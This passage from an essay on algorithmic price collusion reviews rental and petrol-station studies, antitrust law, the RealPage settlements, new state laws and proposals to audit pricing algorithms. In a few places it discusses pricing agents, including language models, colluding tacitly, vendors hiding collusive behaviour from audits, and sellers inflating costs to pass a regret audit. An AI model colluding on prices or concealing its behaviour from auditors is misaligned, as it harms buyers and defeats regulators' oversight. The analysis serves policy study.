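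The estimated $25 effect of joint pricing is small compared with the uncertainty in the competitive margin. For a landlord with one building, that margin is roughly 1/e of the rent, where e is the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. The 2026 version of the paper gives a median e of 3.26, for a margin of 31%. CEA (2024), an analysis by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used 4.79 from an earlier draft, which gives a margin of 21%. On a rent of $1,374, the difference is about $135 a month, more than five times the estimated effect. This uncertainty affects the conduct test less than a direct price comparison, because the test uses the variation in margins between buildings as well as their level.

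A PYMNTS article draws on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the effect is so small. When buildings are nearly full, they have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so they put little pressure on each other's rents even without collusion. Landlords may also leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer. An auditor could mistake this for a cartel keeping apartments off the market.

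Landlords who did not use the software would have been a poor benchmark. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords' margins were 49% above the most profitable competitive level from 2009 to 2011, apparently because they were slow to cut rents in the recession. From 2016 to 2019, their margins were 29% below that level. Users of the software charged less than other landlords during the recession and more during the recovery, partly because they adjusted rents faster.

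Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that when sellers pool their data, prices can change even in an equilibrium without collusion. To judge landlords who share data through their software, an auditor would therefore need a competitive benchmark in which landlords have the same shared information.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software and do not claim to know how joint pricing arose. They suggest that it could be written into the code, or that learning algorithms could have discovered it. The software might also estimate demand as if each landlord had no rivals, the mistake that led some of Wu and Zeevi's simulated sellers to the fully collusive price. The test finds rents above the competitive level, but it cannot show that anyone would have punished a landlord for undercutting.

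### Petrol prices before and after adoption

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) compared German petrol stations' margins before and after they appeared to adopt pricing algorithms, which did not require estimating demand or calculating an equilibrium. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices.

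According to Lee's summary of the main result, margins in local markets with two competing stations rose after both had adopted an algorithm, but not when only one had. Calder-Wang and Kim add that prices did not rise at stations with no local competitor. If the algorithm had simply predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

This method uses a station's own earlier margin in place of the competitive benchmark. Subtracting the wholesale price of fuel removes the largest cost, and comparing adopters with other stations over the same months removes changes that affected all stations. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the earlier margin was competitive, but the result therefore shows only that margins rose, not that they ended up above the static Nash level. If the stations had been in a price war before they adopted the software, for example, their margins could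 have risen towards the competitive level.

An increase that appears only when both stations adopt pricing software could also arise without collusion if the software leaves rivals out of its demand estimates, as the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's simulations do. If only one seller used such software and its rival's price stayed the same, prices would remain competitive. If both used it and their prices happened to move together, prices could rise by a third, although neither seller would punish undercutting.

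Stations also choose when to adopt. If competing stations tend to buy software when they expect a nearby rival to close or local demand to grow, margins might have risen anyway. A structural break can have another cause, such as a new manager, so some of the adoption dates may be wrong.

### What auditors of AI agents may lack

The California benchmark required data only on the supply side of the market. Customers used the same amount of power at any wholesale price, and every megawatt-hour was interchangeable, so no one had to estimate what electricity was worth to buyers. With the marginal-contribution benchmark for a single buyer, an auditor of data vendors would have to estimate what the data is worth to that buyer, but could usually do without cost records like those used in California.

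Electricity researchers could also check their benchmarks against periods when they had independent reasons to expect competitive prices, such as California's wet winters. A market where AI agents have always set prices may have no such period. If prices in that market are above the auditor's benchmark, the cause could be collusion or an error in the estimates.

The rental study could compare 203 local markets, where the share of apartments using the software ranged from about 3% to 69%. The petrol study had stations that adopted at different times. Adoption of AI agents could vary much less, for instance if most sellers on a platform switched to the same language model within a few weeks. Any change in margins would then also reflect everything else that changed in those weeks, and there would be few unaffected sellers for comparison. A platform could avoid this by giving sellers access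 to a new agent on randomly chosen dates, with all competitors starting together in some local markets or product categories and separately in others.

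## Would a price above the benchmark count as evidence in law?

In the United States, a price above the benchmark could count as evidence, but it would not prove a violation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between firms. If two sellers in the standard test market charge 1.80 when the static Nash price is 1.47, a court will ask whether they agreed to charge that price.

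### Why a high price is not enough

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about alleged predatory pricing of cigarettes, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process in which firms in a concentrated market may recognize their shared interests and arrive at supra-competitive prices. The Court called this process "not in itself unlawful". Hartline and colleagues point to earlier rulings, from 1939 and 1946, that found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, and they describe the present requirement for one as controversial.

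One reason for the requirement is that tacit collusion looks much like ordinary business sense. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner knows that the other would match a price cut within minutes, so neither cuts, though they may never have spoken.

The other reason is that a court would struggle to stop it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A judge would have to order each station owner to set prices without thinking about how the other would react.

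Conspirators rarely put their agreement in writing, so courts let plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence. Parallel high prices are not enough, and the plaintiff also needs a "plus factor", which is evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A secret meeting just before a price rise might qualify, as might a decision that would make no sense for a firm unless its rivals had promised to do the same.

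Comparing the price with the static Nash price seems to provide that last kind of evidence, because a seller charging 1.80 could earn more this round by undercutting. But a seller that expects retaliation has its own reasons to hold the price. The same defence could apply to the two data-feed sellers that take turns. Both patterns are suspicious but consistent with lawful tacit collusion.

### What a benchmark can still do

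A benchmark can help a court interpret other evidence. If two sellers exchanged messages about pricing and their prices then rose from 1.47 to 1.80, the defendants might blame higher costs or more loyal customers. An economist can check that explanation by recomputing the static Nash price with the new costs and demand. The calculation can also help the defence, because 1.80 is the competitive price if μ has doubled.

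Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court needs to estimate what buyers would have paid without the unlawful conduct. The overcharge is the difference between that price and what they actually paid. If the benchmark is 1.47, sellers who conspired to charge 1.80 overcharged by 0.33 per unit. A benchmark error that hardly affects detection can change the damages substantially. If the benchmark should have been 1.57, the price of 1.80 still looks high, but the damages fall by about 30%.

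The static Nash price may also be the wrong comparison for damages. Suppose that without the agreement, the sellers' agents would have learned to charge 1.62 on their own. Charging that price would have been lawful, so the agreement caused an overcharge of only 0.18.

Benchmarks are probably most useful for deciding whom to investigate. A seller wrongly flagged at that stage faces an inquiry instead of a fine. Investigators can also ask for evidence that prices don't provide, such as emails, the agents' instructions and contracts with software vendors.

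### The RealPage cases

In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, the rental software company, and added six property managers to the case the following January. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement by landlords, one to share nonpublic data, such as signed rents and renewal offers, and one to use software that aligned their pricing. The department argues that landlords who adopted the software understood that it would likely have this effect on pricing. On that theory, the government can allege an agreement even if no landlord discussed rents with another.

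The government did not need to calculate a competitive rent to make this argument, but it did allege that some features, which RealPage called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms cover the data and the design of the software:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use rival landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
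- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
- Any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical.

None of these terms caps rents or compares them with a benchmark.

The settlement needs a court's approval. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the government defended it against criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. In July, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, still referred to the approval as a future event.

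Willow Bridge's terms also restrict nonpublic data, but not public data, which includes any rent a landlord would quote to a prospective tenant. A pricing agent that tracked rivals' advertised rents and learned to raise its own rents when theirs rose would not break the data rules.

Renters brought their own lawsuits. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the class settlements in October 2026. The rent increases that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated come to about $1.26 billion a year, and the nearly $360 million in settlements is less than a third of that. The comparison is rough because the settlements cover a different set of landlords and years, and plaintiffs usually accept less to avoid the risk of losing. The federal settlement with Greystar, another of the property managers, included no compensation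 for renters, according to Courthouse News.

Because these defendants settled, no trial has tested the government's theory against them. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to let their case against RealPage continue. The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

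### New laws and a federal bill

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else to adopt the recommended price. The law does not define coercion, which worries the law firm Morgan Lewis (*California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025).

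The same law makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. A plaintiff who could show that rivals used the same software and charged well above the benchmark might therefore get far enough to demand the software's records, but would still have to prove the agreement to win.

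New York's law covers only rental housing but goes further. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords, analyses them and recommends terms. The law treats knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on those recommendations as an unlawful agreement, even if the data are public.

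The plaintiff also does not have to show that rents rose. Multifamily Dive reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, defended the ban by arguing that pricing algorithms can enable landlords to charge far more than a competitive market would yield. The benchmark is a reason for having the law, but it is not part of proving a violation. A landlord would have broken the rule even if the software recommended lower rents, as Calder-Wang and Kim found such software did in a recession.

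RealPage sued to block New York's law in November 2025. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment by restricting speech, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). James asked the court to dismiss the suit in January 2026.

U.S. senators introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in January 2025, and the bill went to the Judiciary Committee. Its full title describes a ban on pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion through nonpublic competitor data, along with an audit tool for enforcers. The ban therefore depends on which data an algorithm uses, as the RealPage settlement does.

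### Britain and the European Union

British competition law, enforced by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) gives the example of two poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the plan. Rivals can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm provider.

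The CMA's power to conduct market investigations matters more for a benchmark, because it may let the CMA remedy coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. Evidence that two independent agents were holding prices at 1.80 could therefore lead to action in Britain even if nobody had broken the law. The CMA also screens markets for algorithmic collusion, but it treats the results as part of a wider body of evidence.

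The European Commission enforces a similar ban on agreements and concerted practices. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission warns that sensitive information can pass between competitors through a shared pricing tool, and that firms remain responsible for prices their algorithms set. EU law still allows a firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices.

| Rule | What it turns on | Use for a competitive benchmark |
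|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreement | Supporting evidence and damages |
| RealPage settlement | Shared nonpublic data and software design | None needed to show a breach |
| California's 2025 law | Shared software, plus conspiracy or coercion | May help a conspiracy case survive early dismissal |
| New York's 2025 law | Shared software | None needed to show a violation |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | Nonpublic competitor data | Possible use in audits |
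| UK and EU bans | Agreement or concerted practice, including indirect information exchange | Screening and supporting evidence |
| UK market investigations | How the market works and its outcomes | Direct evidence of a problem |

### Should the law regulate the algorithm instead?

Most of these rules do not cover two language models that reach a price of 1.80 by watching each other's posted prices, because their owners have made no agreement and the models have exchanged no private data.

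Harrington argues that the law can hold software to a stricter standard than people. Courts look for communication because they cannot read a manager's mind, but they can inspect an algorithm or run it. He has proposed banning algorithms with certain properties, such as a strategy of punishing rivals' price cuts.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that inspecting an agent's source code or testing it with simulated inputs would work well. The source code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour, and handing it over could expose trade secrets. Simulated inputs can cover only a small share of the situations an agent will meet. A vendor could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

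Hartline and colleagues would rather use the regret audit to test the data an algorithm produces while setting real prices. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner discussed a similar requirement informally in 2023. Hartline and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, or legal protection, for algorithms that pass.

This approach offers an answer to Breyer. A manager can hardly ignore that a rival will react to a price cut, but a programmer can build an agent that takes rivals' prices as given, and the audit can check whether it behaves that way. A seller can also comply whatever its rivals do. It could not be sure of complying with a ban on prices above the static Nash level, because calculating that level requires knowing its rivals' costs.

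The audit would outlaw conduct that is legal for people. The two petrol station owners would fail it because each could earn more today by undercutting the other, and so would software that priced exactly as they do. Hartline and colleagues accept this, and they count even some algorithms that simply learn how their rivals respond as collusive. Someone who regards the station owners' behaviour as ordinary oligopoly pricing will find that definition too broad.

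Rules about communication avoid this problem. A shopkeeper doesn't need an economist to understand and follow an instruction not to discuss prices with competitors, and a court can look for messages instead of choosing between two estimates of demand. Such rules also don't penalize sellers whose agents reach high prices by accident, as identical bandit algorithms can. But pricing agents may not need to communicate except through prices, in which case the rules would not protect buyers who pay 1.80.

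Hartline and colleagues call bans on implicit information exchange counterproductive. They prove that agents with vanishing calibrated regret sometimes cannot avoid generating useful information about each other. A ban on all such information would therefore also ban some competitive learning.

That is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it is weaker against the laws legislators have passed. The agents in the theorem learn only from their own payoffs, whereas New York's law concerns software that gathers data from several landlords. The paper also groups California's law with complete bans on algorithms, although that law leaves shared pricing software legal unless there is a conspiracy or coercion. Hartline and colleagues want closer scrutiny of shared vendors and pooled data, so their position is closer to the legislators' than their criticism suggests.

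A safe harbour would also need limits. Colluding sellers who inflate their costs can pass the regret audit, and full immunity would then protect them even if investigators later found emails arranging the scheme. Lawmakers could avoid this by blocking only claims based on pricing patterns and keeping evidence of an actual agreement admissible.
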